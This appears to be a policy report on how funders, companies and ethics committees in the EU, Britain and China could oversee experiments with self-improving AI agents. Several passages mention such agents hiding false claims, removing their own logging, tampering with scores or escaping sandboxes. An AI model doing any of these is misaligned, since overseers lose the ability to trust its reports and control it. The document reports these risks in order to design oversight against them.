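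Anthropic also did not need outside approval for the June policy. A federal agency that introduced such a rule would normally have to publish its reasons and could face a challenge in court. Anthropic's critics had to rely on embarrassing the company, which worked because several of them were well known and Anthropic had disclosed the policy itself. A lecturer whose account stops working for no clear reason has much less influence than those critics had.

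Companies are therefore well placed to stop an agent that is causing damage, but not to decide which AI research academics should do. A university would do well to accept contract terms that let a company stop such an agent, and to try to limit the company's power over what academics study.

### What a university could negotiate

The most useful term would be a written statement that publishing research on self-improving agents does not count as building a competing product. The company could exclude commercial sales and training on its models' answers from this exemption. Researchers would then know whether a project was allowed before spending a year on it.

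A university should also ask for notice whenever the company blocks a request, switches models or deliberately weakens an answer. For ongoing experiments, it could ask for a fixed model version and several months' warning before the company withdraws it. The company would still need the power to cut off a dangerous run immediately, but it could agree to give a reason within a day and let the researchers appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

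The university could let the company read a paper for 30 days before publication to check for security flaws and confidential information. It should not give the company any right to block unfavourable results. A company has reason to dislike a paper showing that its model cheats, but that is one of the most useful things such a project could find.

In return, the university could offer the company the safety protocol that a funder might require, signed by the university's safety officer. The company would learn about the container, the spending limit and the stop command, which it cannot see from the requests. It could then loosen its filters for that project without judging the research. Longpre and colleagues similarly suggested that universities vouch for researchers.

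A single computer science department has little bargaining power because its spending hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue. A group of universities would have more, as would NSF when it accepts donated credits for NAIRR. But even a good contract would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the company could not promise access that the government had restricted. A team whose experiment cannot be interrupted should test a second model before starting.

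## What do European and British funders require?

Every applicant to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, must state whether the project develops or uses AI and, if so, what ethical problems that could cause. NSF's general instructions contain no similar requirement. Horizon Europe has a budget of about €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025), and British universities can apply because Britain pays to take part.

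### From application to grant agreement

The Commission calls its process the ethics appraisal. EU law requires applicants to identify all foreseeable ethics issues in a project's aims, methods and likely impact, as Fernandez-Ranada explains in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), a briefing for applicants. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes the steps:

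1. Applicants answer yes-or-no questions in nine categories, ranging from human embryos to AI. If any answer is yes, they describe the issues and how they will comply with the law, in two sections of up to 5,000 characters each.
2. Ethics experts screen the proposal during or shortly after the scientific evaluation, and they read all of it, not only the ethics form. They can clear it, clear it with conditions or send it for a full assessment.
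3. At least four outside experts carry out a full assessment. They can clear the project, add requirements or ask for more information. They can refuse it only after a second assessment.
4. Any requirements become deliverables in the grant agreement, which are documents the team has to submit.
5. While the project runs, the Commission can order ethics checks, reviews and audits.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) warns that an applicant's self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so auditors may later check whether the team did what it promised. For example, if a team wrote that its agent would have no internet access, that restriction could become a contractual duty.

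A team that breaks its obligations can lose part of the grant, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026). The programme's model grant agreement also lets the Commission suspend all or part of a grant, or end it, for a serious breach, including a breach of ethics rules. The Commission could therefore halt only the risky experiment, as the sample NSF condition would allow.

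Teams must also contact the Commission immediately if an unexpected ethical problem arises. An agent escaping its sandbox would clearly qualify.

### A self-improving agent on the form

A French university seeking money to repeat the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment with an agent that also helps with laboratory research might find a suitable call in the current Horizon Europe programme. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025) sets aside about €90 million for AI in science, including automated scientific discovery.

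The application form has a single question about AI, as the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026) shows. Applicants who answer yes must explain whether the AI could raise concerns "related to human rights and values". The Commission's 2021 guide breaks this down into five questions for Horizon projects. Officials still direct applicants to the guide, and every ethics report tells grant holders to follow it.

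The answers below are judgements about how a reasonable applicant might respond for a sandboxed coding agent.

| Question | Where it appears | Likely answer | Closer look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there human participants? | Form | No | No |
| Does the project reuse personal data from existing sources? | Form | Yes, because test tasks can include programmers' names | Unlikely, especially if the team removes the names |
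| Will personal data leave the EU? | Form | Yes, if a US model company receives those names | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Could any substance or process harm people, now or through later use of the results? | Form | Arguable | Yes, if the applicant says yes |
| Does the project develop or use AI? | Form and guide | Yes | Not on its own |
| Could the AI discriminate against people? | Guide | No | No |
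| Does it replace or influence human decisions? | Guide | Not decisions about people's lives or rights | No |
| Could it harm society through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses"? | Guide | Yes, through cyberattacks or lost programming jobs | Yes |
| Does it raise other issues, such as deceptive AI? | Guide | Yes, since one earlier agent hid its own false claims | Yes |

An applicant who read only the form could reasonably answer that a coding agent has little to do with human rights, and never mention the sandbox. The last two questions in the guide are much better. The question about alternative uses covers downstream risk, because it requires the team to justify developing the technology at all and to describe how it will reduce the harm.

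The question about harmful processes also mentions later use of the results. It was probably written with chemicals and microbes in mind, and Ljubljana's examples are of that kind, but the wording doesn't exclude software.

Some of the answers would change if members of the public interacted with the agent. Fernandez-Ranada counts people as research participants if a project recruits or observes them, or if it may influence, manipulate or direct them in any other way. This is much broader than the American definition. The Linux maintainers who received the Minnesota patches would almost certainly count. So would people who chatted with a self-rewriting agent like Hope, even if the researchers recorded only the agent's faults.

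A study like Zurich's Reddit experiment would probably go to full assessment, because the Commission's examples of serious cases include covert methods or deception that may harm participants, and systematic profiling of individuals. A sandboxed coding agent resembles none of those examples. Ljubljana's list of serious issues includes "potential misuse", but the form has no separate box for misuse, so the applicant or an alert expert would have to raise it.

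If the experts did look closely, they could require the team to submit a test report on its container as a deliverable, or to appoint an independent ethics adviser. The adviser must come from outside both the project and the university and report regularly to the funder. An ethics adviser would therefore be more independent than a university's own safety officer, but may know little about containers.

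Projects whose results could be misused for crime or terrorism go through a separate security appraisal, which can lead to stricter limits on publication. The Commission can limit how much detail a team publishes, and if it classes results as sensitive, the team needs written approval before disclosing them. In principle, the Commission could therefore stop a team from releasing an agent that was good at breaking into computers, though it is unlikely to do this with an ordinary coding agent.

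If some risks cannot be identified yet, the Commission lets applicants describe a procedure for finding and dealing with them instead. This suits self-improving agents, whose later versions do not exist when the team applies. The team could promise, for example, to read the code of each new top-scoring version before the next round begins.

### What simplification changed

The Commission has kept the ethics steps in its recent efforts to simplify Horizon Europe. The main measures for 2026 and 2027 are fewer and shorter topics, more lump-sum payments and simpler proposal templates.

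But the Commission has weakened a technical check on AI that ethics experts used to rely on. Karatzas (2022) explained in slides from the programme's early years that scientific evaluators had to assess the technical robustness of any AI system in a proposal, including resistance to attack, a fallback plan and general safety. The ethics experts then took that assessment into account.

According to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), applicants since the 2025 work programme have had to demonstrate robustness only if their topic specifically requires it, and evaluators assess it only then. The briefing also tells scientific evaluators that they do not need to comment on ethics. A proposal for a self-improving agent could therefore reach the ethics experts without anyone qualified having judged its sandbox.

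The change makes sense for most projects. A historian who uses AI to transcribe letters should not have to prove that the software can resist an attack. For agents that run their own code, the Commission could restore the check by adding a sentence to the relevant topics.

The rules for the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, are still under negotiation. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of €175 billion. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), dated 24 June, sets out the national governments' partial position and leaves the amounts open until they agree on the EU's overall budget. The European Parliament also has to agree. The Commission's proposal would allow funding for dual-use research, whereas the current programme funds only work with a civil focus. If that change is adopted, questions about misuse will matter more than they do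 now.

### Ethics by design when the agent does the designing

For AI projects, the Commission recommends ethics by design, in which developers build ethical requirements into a system from the start. Its separate 2021 guidelines divide development into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting data, detailed design, and testing. Each phase has its own tasks, and during detailed design, for example, developers should check their algorithms for bias.

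A self-improving agent disrupts this order. People set the objective and build the first version, but the agent then repeats the detailed design and much of the testing in every round. If the developers check the agent only once, before the first round, they learn little about version 50.

The method can still work if the team puts the checks where the agent cannot edit them. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program could reject any agent that had removed its own logging. The early phases would matter more than usual, because the agent optimises whatever score the researchers choose, and nothing in the loop will reward honesty if they leave it out of the score.

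The Commission's guide also requires AI systems to allow human oversight, traceability and auditing. Archiving every version of an agent's scaffold satisfies much of this requirement, but archiving works less well for an agent that retrains its own model.

### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly exempts experiments like these. It does not apply to AI systems or models that researchers develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

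A sandboxed coding agent at a university would qualify under both exemptions. Publishing its code with a paper probably wouldn't change that, since the Act applies to systems that someone supplies commercially or puts into service. If a company later built a product on the code, the Act could apply to that product.

It is less clear whether an agent that talks to the public would be exempt. The second exemption would not cover a real-world test, but the team could argue that the first applied because the agent existed only for research. Even if that argument failed, the team might have to do little more than tell people they were dealing with an AI, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring or policing, and to the developers of large general-purpose models.

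The exemption makes sense because, without it, academics would have to complete conformity paperwork designed for products, even for prototypes that last a week. But it also means the funder's appraisal may be the only time an EU body asks about a self-improving agent experiment before it starts. The appraisal applies whether or not the Act does, but only to projects seeking EU funding, so a French team that paid for its own model access could avoid both the appraisal and the Act.

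The Commission's guide does not explain this, because it still describes the AI Act as a proposal awaiting adoption. Eurostars, a European funding scheme for small companies, has a more current guide for applicants. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) added information on the Act in 2023 and more on its implementation in 2025.

Two of the European Commission's advisory groups have called for more caution about AI in general. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement on 16 November 2026, a step that DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) calls unusual. The groups argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. They want the EU to keep its existing rules strong, match the pace of development to the danger, evaluate AI independently of the companies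 that make it, and learn from failures and near misses.

The abstract of *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, does not mention research grants, but two of its ideas would transfer easily to them. The advisers want stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are high-risk, "highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". A sandboxed agent is highly autonomous, but a team can usually undo its changes by restoring an old version, whereas an agent that sends emails cannot take them back. Ethics experts could usefully also ask whether an agent's actions can be reversed. The second idea is to collect near misses, which the Commission could do through the project reports it already requires.

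### Britain's responsible-innovation framework

British funders ask for less paperwork and give researchers more discretion. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the umbrella body for the public research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's computer science. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* calls for open and timely discussion of what research might lead to that goes beyond "ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation".

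EPSRC's version, which dates from 2013, has four parts known as AREA:

- **Anticipate** the possible effects of the research, including unintended ones.
- **Reflect** on its purpose, and on what remains uncertain.
- **Engage** other people in discussing it.
- **Act** on the answers by changing the research.

A team working on a self-improving agent might anticipate that others will run its code without a sandbox, and reflect on whether the experiment needs an agent that can edit its own improvement procedure. The team could then ask volunteer maintainers of open-source software whether they would accept patches from such an agent, and drop that part of the project if they refused.

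Very little of this is compulsory in all projects. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* says there is "no prescriptive overarching checklist" and that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or even unwarranted. In other fields, EPSRC may strongly recommend or require such consideration. A call for proposals on self-improving agents could therefore require it without changing the framework.

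Most UKRI applications include a section on ethics and responsible innovation, and applicants who see no issues must explain why. UKRI's grant terms also make the university responsible for getting any ethics approval the work needs. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* describes how doctoral students in EPSRC-funded training centres at some universities must take a course in responsible innovation. UKRI now also asks applicants to consider responsible innovation when they seek money to put research into practice, according to Imperial College London's *Responsible Research Innovation*.

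An applicant can satisfy most of these duties with a thoughtful paragraph. Unlike Horizon Europe, UKRI does not send every promising proposal to separate ethics experts, so its ordinary reviewers decide whether the paragraph is good enough.

### How far British ethics committees can look

Except in fields such as health research, British law lets universities decide what their research ethics committees review. Most policies start with human participants, human tissue and personal data, but a university can add other risks. Unlike an American IRB, the committee can consider long-term effects if the university's policy requires it.

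Clear British policies on AI research without human participants are hard to find. The University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* lists ethics review under "Anticipate", beside a tool for profiling research risks, and tells researchers to "explore possible impacts" on the economy, society and the environment. This is planning advice, and a team working with a sandboxed agent could follow it without applying to an ethics committee.

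The ethics committee at Dublin City University has its own AI form, *Guiding questions for self-assessment on use of artificial intelligence in research* (2024), which is "based on the ethics issues checklist used in the EU ethics self-assessment" and keeps the five yes-or-no questions. These are mostly about what the AI could do, so they would make sense for a project with no participants, provided the committee accepted such projects.

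A British university could quickly copy this form, but it would need to say which projects must use it. If only studies with human participants had to complete it, experiments on sandboxed agents would not be covered. The university would also need reviewers who understood the answers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has found that committees often lack expertise in AI.

### Does any of this change research?

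Critics regard such procedures as form-filling. A research office can supply standard paragraphs on fairness and human oversight, and an applicant can reuse them without changing the experiment. Language models have made this even easier. The Commission lets applicants draft proposals with AI if they disclose it and check the result, so an agent's developers could have a similar model write the ethics section.

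The Commission replies in its guide that time spent on the self-assessment "is not wasted", because the exercise improves the project and can speed up approval. A better reply is that the grant agreement makes the answers binding. How much the form achieves therefore depends on whether the experts insist on promises that an auditor can check.

A British case from 2011 shows that a funder can make such a review affect a project. EPSRC co-funded SPICE, a project on cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. The team planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon about a kilometre high and spray it out. The test had no human participants and was physically harmless, but people worried about what it might lead to.

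EPSRC made the test depend on a "stage gate", a review partway through the project. An independent panel considered safety, compliance with regulations, communication, possible future uses, and the views of the public. It was satisfied with the first two and wanted more work on the others, so EPSRC postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that had created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory research continued. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who were involved in EPSRC's work on responsible innovation, later used the case to develop the ideas behind AREA.

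A stage gate would suit self-improving agents well. A funder could pay for the sandboxed rounds first, then have a panel read the logs before the agent got internet access or began to retrain its own model. The panel would have results to judge, which Horizon's experts do not have when they screen a proposal. But SPICE was a very public project on a controversial subject, and a coding experiment would attract far less attention.

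There is little evidence about ordinary projects. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study based on surveys and interviews with EPSRC-funded researchers and doctoral students, noted that hardly anyone had tested whether training in responsible innovation changes how people design technology. There seems to be no public evaluation of whether Horizon Europe's appraisal changes AI projects, and no published count of how many projects it has flagged or refused.

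The Commission could fill part of that gap with little extra work, because it already has the ethics reports. It could publish how many AI proposals went to full assessment each year and what requirements the experts added. It could also compare the original plans of a random sample of those projects with what the teams did.

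## What does China's mandatory review of AI research cover?

The Chinese government requires universities to review some AI research even if it has no human participants. This requirement applies regardless of who funds the work, so a Chinese team could not avoid review by turning down a grant, whereas a French team can avoid the Horizon Europe appraisal that way.

Two sets of rules require this review. The first covers science in general and took effect in December 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The second covers AI. Ten government bodies, including the ministries of industry, science and education, adopted it on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published it in early April. The newsletter Geopolitechs provides an unofficial translation in *China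 Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The AI measures took effect immediately, and the 2023 measures apply to anything they don't cover.

### From risk assessment to decision

Article 2 of the 2023 measures covers studies of people, studies of laboratory animals, and research that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Article 2 of the AI measures has a similar list and adds human dignity. Like the Menlo Report, these rules address the possible effects of research as well as who takes part in it.

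Neither article says how large a risk has to be. The 2023 measures define an ethical risk as one "identified from an ethical perspective", which is not much help. The procedure is clearer:

1. The project leader assesses the risks, using a method written by the university's ethics committee. If the project falls under Article 2, the leader must apply for review.
2. The application describes the algorithm, data, funding, tests and expected uses. It also includes a risk assessment, a plan for monitoring and emergencies, and a written commitment to follow research ethics.
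3. The committee chooses a procedure. A normal review needs a meeting of at least five members, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.
4. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, though it can take longer over complex cases. A researcher who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee.
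5. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. In the meantime, the leader must promptly report any change in the risks.

The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the university. For AI projects, it needs experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law.

A university without a capable committee must send its applications to an outside service centre, which local or national authorities can set up. Researchers without an institution must also use one. In China, an independent developer like Ganesan, who built the Infinity Machine, would therefore have to apply to a centre if the project fell under Article 2. In the United States, the main outside check on such a person is the model provider's terms.

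### A sandboxed agent before the committee

If a Chinese university repeated the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the project leader could argue that an agent solving programming tasks in a container does not threaten health or public order. The committee could reply that applicants must assess the risks of the technology's expected uses, and that a better coding agent could help someone attack computers.

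Both readings are plausible. Since the leader makes the first assessment, a team that considers its agent harmless might never apply. Local rules can be clearer. The Chongqing science bureau's 2024 guidelines for the city, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, list AI research and development as a separate review category, so a team there would find it harder to argue that the rules don't cover its agent.

If the project did go to review, the committee would consider six matters. The questions in the right column are illustrative.

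| Matter | What the AI measures ask | What a committee could ask about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the work have value, and are its risks reasonable for the benefits? | Does the experiment need an agent that can edit its own improvement procedure? |
| Fairness | Do the data and algorithms avoid bias and discrimination? | Do the test tasks represent the work people will give the agent? |
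| Controllability | Can users intervene, and are there monitoring and emergency plans? | Who can stop the run, and can the agent disable the stop command? |
| Transparency | Does the team disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | Can a person read each change the agent makes to itself? |
| Accountability | Do logs make every stage traceable? | Can the agent alter its own logs? |
| Privacy | Does the team protect personal data? | Do the test tasks contain programmers' names? |

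The questions about control and logs fit this experiment much better than most of what Stanford's panel usually asks. But the measures only require the team to keep logs, not to keep them out of the system's reach, and the Darwin Gödel Machine was able to reach its log. A committee without a software engineer might accept the team's promise to keep logs without asking whether the system could reach them.

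The follow-up rule does not suit fast experiments, because eighty rounds could be over long before the first annual review. A Chinese committee could set a shorter interval, or require the team to report back before it changes the underlying model or opens network access. The 2023 measures require researchers to tell the committee if a change of plan may have altered the risks, but they were written for changes made by people. If every edit by the agent counted as a change of plan, the committee would receive dozens of reports from one run.

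The 2023 measures require an international joint project that falls under Article 2 to pass whatever ethics review each partner's country prescribes, so it may need more than one approval. The Mendel Gödel Machine paper, for example, lists addresses at universities in China and Germany for its lead authors. If only China prescribed a review for such an experiment, only the Chinese committee would review it.

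### Expert re-examination

Some projects need a second review after the university's committee has approved them. The university applies to the provincial government, or to a national department if it belongs to one. That authority appoints at least five experts, none from the university's committee, to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. Two-thirds of the panel must agree, and the university should hear back within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The two stages together can take two months or more. After that, the committee must review the project at least every six months.

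This second stage applies to the development of three kinds of AI system:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health

A self-improving coding agent comes closest to the third. It is highly autonomous, and it arguably makes decisions when it chooses what to change about itself. But working on programming exercises in a sandbox poses little risk to anyone's safety or health, so an ordinary coding agent probably would not qualify. An agent built to find security holes in software might, because the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

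The list sorts systems by where people will use them and what effect they have, and self-modification is not a criterion. A fixed program that dispatches ambulances would probably need re-examination. An agent that retrains its own model and has open internet access might not, even though it would be at the highest level of the containment scheme described earlier for university experiments. An agent that posts on social media to change people's opinions, like the ones in the Zurich study, would fit the list much more clearly, because the second item covers influence on the public.

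The three items are also older than most of this research. They come from the seven-item list in the 2023 measures, where the other four items concern biology and medicine. The industry ministry's explanation of the AI measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the three items in the same words as the science ministry's original Chinese text.

Changing the list would be fairly easy. The ministries of industry and science publish it together with other departments, and can adjust it "as needed" without a new law. They could add an entry like this:

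> Development of AI systems that can run commands and make lasting changes to their own code, instructions or model weights without a person approving each change, if they can also retrain their own model or reach people or computers outside the experiment.

This would send the riskier experiments to a government panel and leave sandboxed scaffold experiments to the university. The ministries would have to decide whether access to a company's model counts as reaching an outside computer. If it did, the entry would cover nearly every project that uses a commercial model.

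The government could also issue guidance without changing the list, as it recently did for robots (*智能机器人研发有了伦理指引*, Guangming Daily, 2026). The AI subcommittee of the national ethics commission wrote that guidance to prevent ethical risks during research and development. The idea of an AI system escaping control would not be new to Chinese officials. A state research institute for the electronics industry named loss of control as one of five ethical risks in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025).

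### What is known about practice

Much less is known about how the system works in practice than about what the rules require. The industry ministry ran a trial in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists the trial's tasks as including guiding the creation of committees, exploring service centres and developing technical standards from experience with reviews. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, adds in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* that provincial authorities were to carry out at least three expert re-examinations and use the lessons to update the list.

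There was no sign of results by early December. In August a vice-minister, Xin Guobin, said that several cities were carrying out reviews, but the report in Chengdu Shangbao, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026), does not give the number of committees, projects or refusals. The cities' own final reports may not be very reliable, because the ministry promised publicity and preferential funding to regions that did well.

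Universities must register each ethics committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and report on its work by 31 March every year. They must also register every project that passes re-examination. But neither set of measures requires anyone to publish this information, so it is unclear how many universities have an AI committee, how often researchers apply for review, or whether any committee has reviewed a self-improving agent. The official accounts cite no study of how universities comply, although such studies may exist.

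China's AI ethics committees may well have the same problems as its medical ones, since computer science departments have had less practice at ethics review than hospitals. In an interview with 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said that the competence of institutions' ethics committees varied widely. He wanted committees to hire independent advisers for technologies their members did not understand, and warned that review achieves little if researchers follow the approved plan only on paper.

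Penalties are also hard to assess. The AI measures contain none of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes. They refer instead to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Developers who skipped the review for a sandboxed agent that used no personal data might breach few of the specific duties in those laws.

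The 2023 measures list violations, including starting without a required approval and going beyond what the committee approved. A team that promised to keep its agent offline and then connected it to the internet would probably be committing the second violation. But the university is first responsible for investigating its own researchers, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. A higher authority investigates if the university itself is under suspicion, and the agency that manages a government-funded project investigates violations in that project. None of the accounts of the pilot mentions a penalty against a university.

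### Supporters, critics and "public order"

Chinese supporters mainly welcome the move from principles to procedures. Yao (2026) reported in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* that Wei Yiming called the AI measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the country's ethics system. Wei chairs the industry sector's expert committee on research ethics, so he is not a neutral observer. He also wants engineers to turn ethical principles into measurable indicators, according to Zhu (2026) in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*. That would help with self-improving agents, because "controllable" could then be measured by how many seconds it takes to stop one.

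Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua University professor whom Zhu also quotes, wants oversight to vary with the risk and to leave room for failure. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), an article in a Chinese medical-ethics journal, Zhou Weijia and two co-authors praise the 2023 rules for listing risky projects and dividing responsibility clearly. 王 (2026) argues in *防风险，AI要有伦理边界*, published in the state magazine Banyuetan, that AI needs more careful handling as it becomes more autonomous, which is a good argument for adding self-improving agents to the list of risky projects.

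The most serious criticism concerns the review's purpose, because "public order" can mean preventing political opposition as well as preventing fraud and attacks on hospitals. CSET introduces its translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, by saying that committees must confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The phrase is CSET's interpretation and does not appear in the articles that define the draft's purpose and scope, but it fits the policy's history. A 2021 draft of the policy behind the whole system called for review of research that might endanger social stability, according to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*.

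The re-examination list also supports this reading. It specifically includes systems that can mobilise the public, and doesn't distinguish a network of fake accounts from a tool that helps tenants organise a protest. There are legitimate reasons to review research on mass persuasion, such as the deception in the Zurich study, but the Chinese item would apply even if everyone involved had consented.

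Political control probably matters little for a sandboxed coding agent, because it has no audience. It could matter more for an agent that talks to the public and changes what it says in response. A committee might require the team to stop later versions from discussing certain political subjects, and describe this as a controllability requirement. The public accounts describe no individual decisions, so it is unknown whether committees do this.

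### What could work without the political aim

Several parts of the procedure do not depend on "public order". An emergency plan and a deadline for the committee's decision are useful in any country. The 30-day limit would address a common complaint about review if committees did not routinely extend it.

Service centres may be the most useful idea to copy. A small college is unlikely to have a security engineer with time to inspect containers, but ten colleges could share one. The Chinese measures also bar a centre from re-examining a project it has reviewed. A centre that depended on university fees could still have an incentive to approve too many projects, so a group of universities setting one up would do better to fund it with a fixed annual payment.

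A country that borrowed the procedure would need to rewrite other parts. It could replace "public order" with specific harms, such as breaking into computers, fraud, and deceiving people who have not agreed to take part. It could also narrow the item on public opinion to covert manipulation. Someone outside the committee should hear appeals, and the committee should publish its reasons, with security details removed, so that outsiders can see whether it refused a project because the sandbox was insecure or because officials disliked the subject.

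The choice of experts would matter as much as the wording. Chinese universities must let their committees work independently, but a government authority appoints the panel for the second review. Other countries could have a national academy or a group of universities appoint the panel. A government that wanted to block a line of research would then at least have to persuade experts it had not chosen.

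## Would university committees judge AI risk well?

Most of the schemes described so far leave some decisions to a committee, usually inside the university. Its members may not understand the technology, another committee might decide differently on the same project, and the university may have too much at stake to be impartial. Nearly all the evidence on these problems comes from committees that review research on people, since hardly any committee has experience with self-improving agents.

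### Who would understand the experiment?

The most relevant study of expertise is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). The institute, a British data and AI research body, reviewed the literature on research ethics committees, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It concluded that many committees lacked both technical knowledge of AI and knowledge of the fields where researchers apply it. Members were usually unpaid and short of time. Some committees concentrated on data protection, which they thought they could review without knowing much about AI.

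The institute also found that committees typically review a project once, before it starts, although many of the risks in AI research appear later. It recommended several rounds of review for high-risk projects, committee members from more disciplines, and funding for their time.

These findings are plausible, but they rest on what experts said about committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not test how many known flaws committees could find in a proposal. The workshops also took place before ChatGPT existed. Committee members have probably learned something about AI since then, but using a chatbot doesn't teach them how to inspect a software container. Newer surveys that test members' knowledge of AI are hard to find, and none seems to cover self-improving agents.

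Training committee members may help less than hoped. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* describes a course in general research ethics, not AI, for ethics committee members in Nepal. Afterwards, 21.1% of participants still did not fully understand their duty to protect confidentiality, a much easier subject than agent security.

Most large universities employ people who could judge parts of a self-improving agent experiment. The IT security office can tell whether a container has a route to the internet. Someone who has built agents can see how an agent might tamper with its score. Security researchers may have a fair idea of how attackers would use the published code, although nobody can predict this reliably.

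The people at a university who have built agents are likely to be the applicant's colleagues. They may share students with the applicant, write papers together or compete for the same promotion. At a small college, the applicant may be the only one. US rules for IRBs bar a member with a conflict of interest from taking part in the review but let them answer the board's questions. A colleague could explain how the agent works and leave before the decision, but the remaining members would still depend heavily on that explanation.

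A reviewer at another university would be better. Outside review is easier for software than for most laboratory work, because the reviewer can read the agent's code and the container's settings from anywhere.

Expertise also doesn't guarantee a thorough review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which is one of an IRB's main duties. These panels reviewed medical research at medical institutions, so lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. An AI committee could also correct a protocol's wording without weighing the experiment's risks against its benefits.

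### One protocol, many answers

Researchers can measure consistency by sending the same protocol to many committees. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Green, Lowery and colleagues, reports what happened when one observational study needed approval at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site's board exempted the study, although it did not qualify. Ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

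In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested 12 British committees by sending them the same plan for a trial with premature babies. The national authority that oversees the committees helped, and the members did not know about the other applications. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding babies during a blood transfusion, and would include babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the plan and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

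England's health research authorities also run regular exercises in which about 20 committees review the same real application. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises, one on a herbal treatment for urinary infections and the other on a box for babies who sleep beside their parents. The table shows the decisions in both exercises and in an American genetics study described in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*. The last column, calculated from the decisions, gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the same exercise or study decided differently.

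| Study | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 43 | 1 exemption, 10 quick reviews, 31 full reviews, 1 rejection | 44% |
| Genetics study | 31 | 7 quick reviews, 24 full reviews | 36% |
| Gale and colleagues | 12 | 9 approvals, 3 rejections | 41% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, herbal treatment | 15 | 9 provisional opinions, 6 rejections | 51% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, sleep box | 20 | 15 provisional opinions, 5 rejections | 39% |

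If every committee chose between two outcomes by coin toss, the figure would be about 50%. But ordinary applications probably cause less disagreement than these. Gale and colleagues' plan used recruitment methods uncommon in British trials, and the committees in the two English exercises could not question the researchers. The disagreement in the first two rows is also mostly about how closely to look at a study, not about whether to allow it.

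The committees differed even more in their reasons. In the herbal exercise, they raised 130 distinct points, and only eight of those came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's points that most other committees also raised. That share averaged 23% for the herbal treatment, 35% for the sleep box and 32% for the trial with premature babies.

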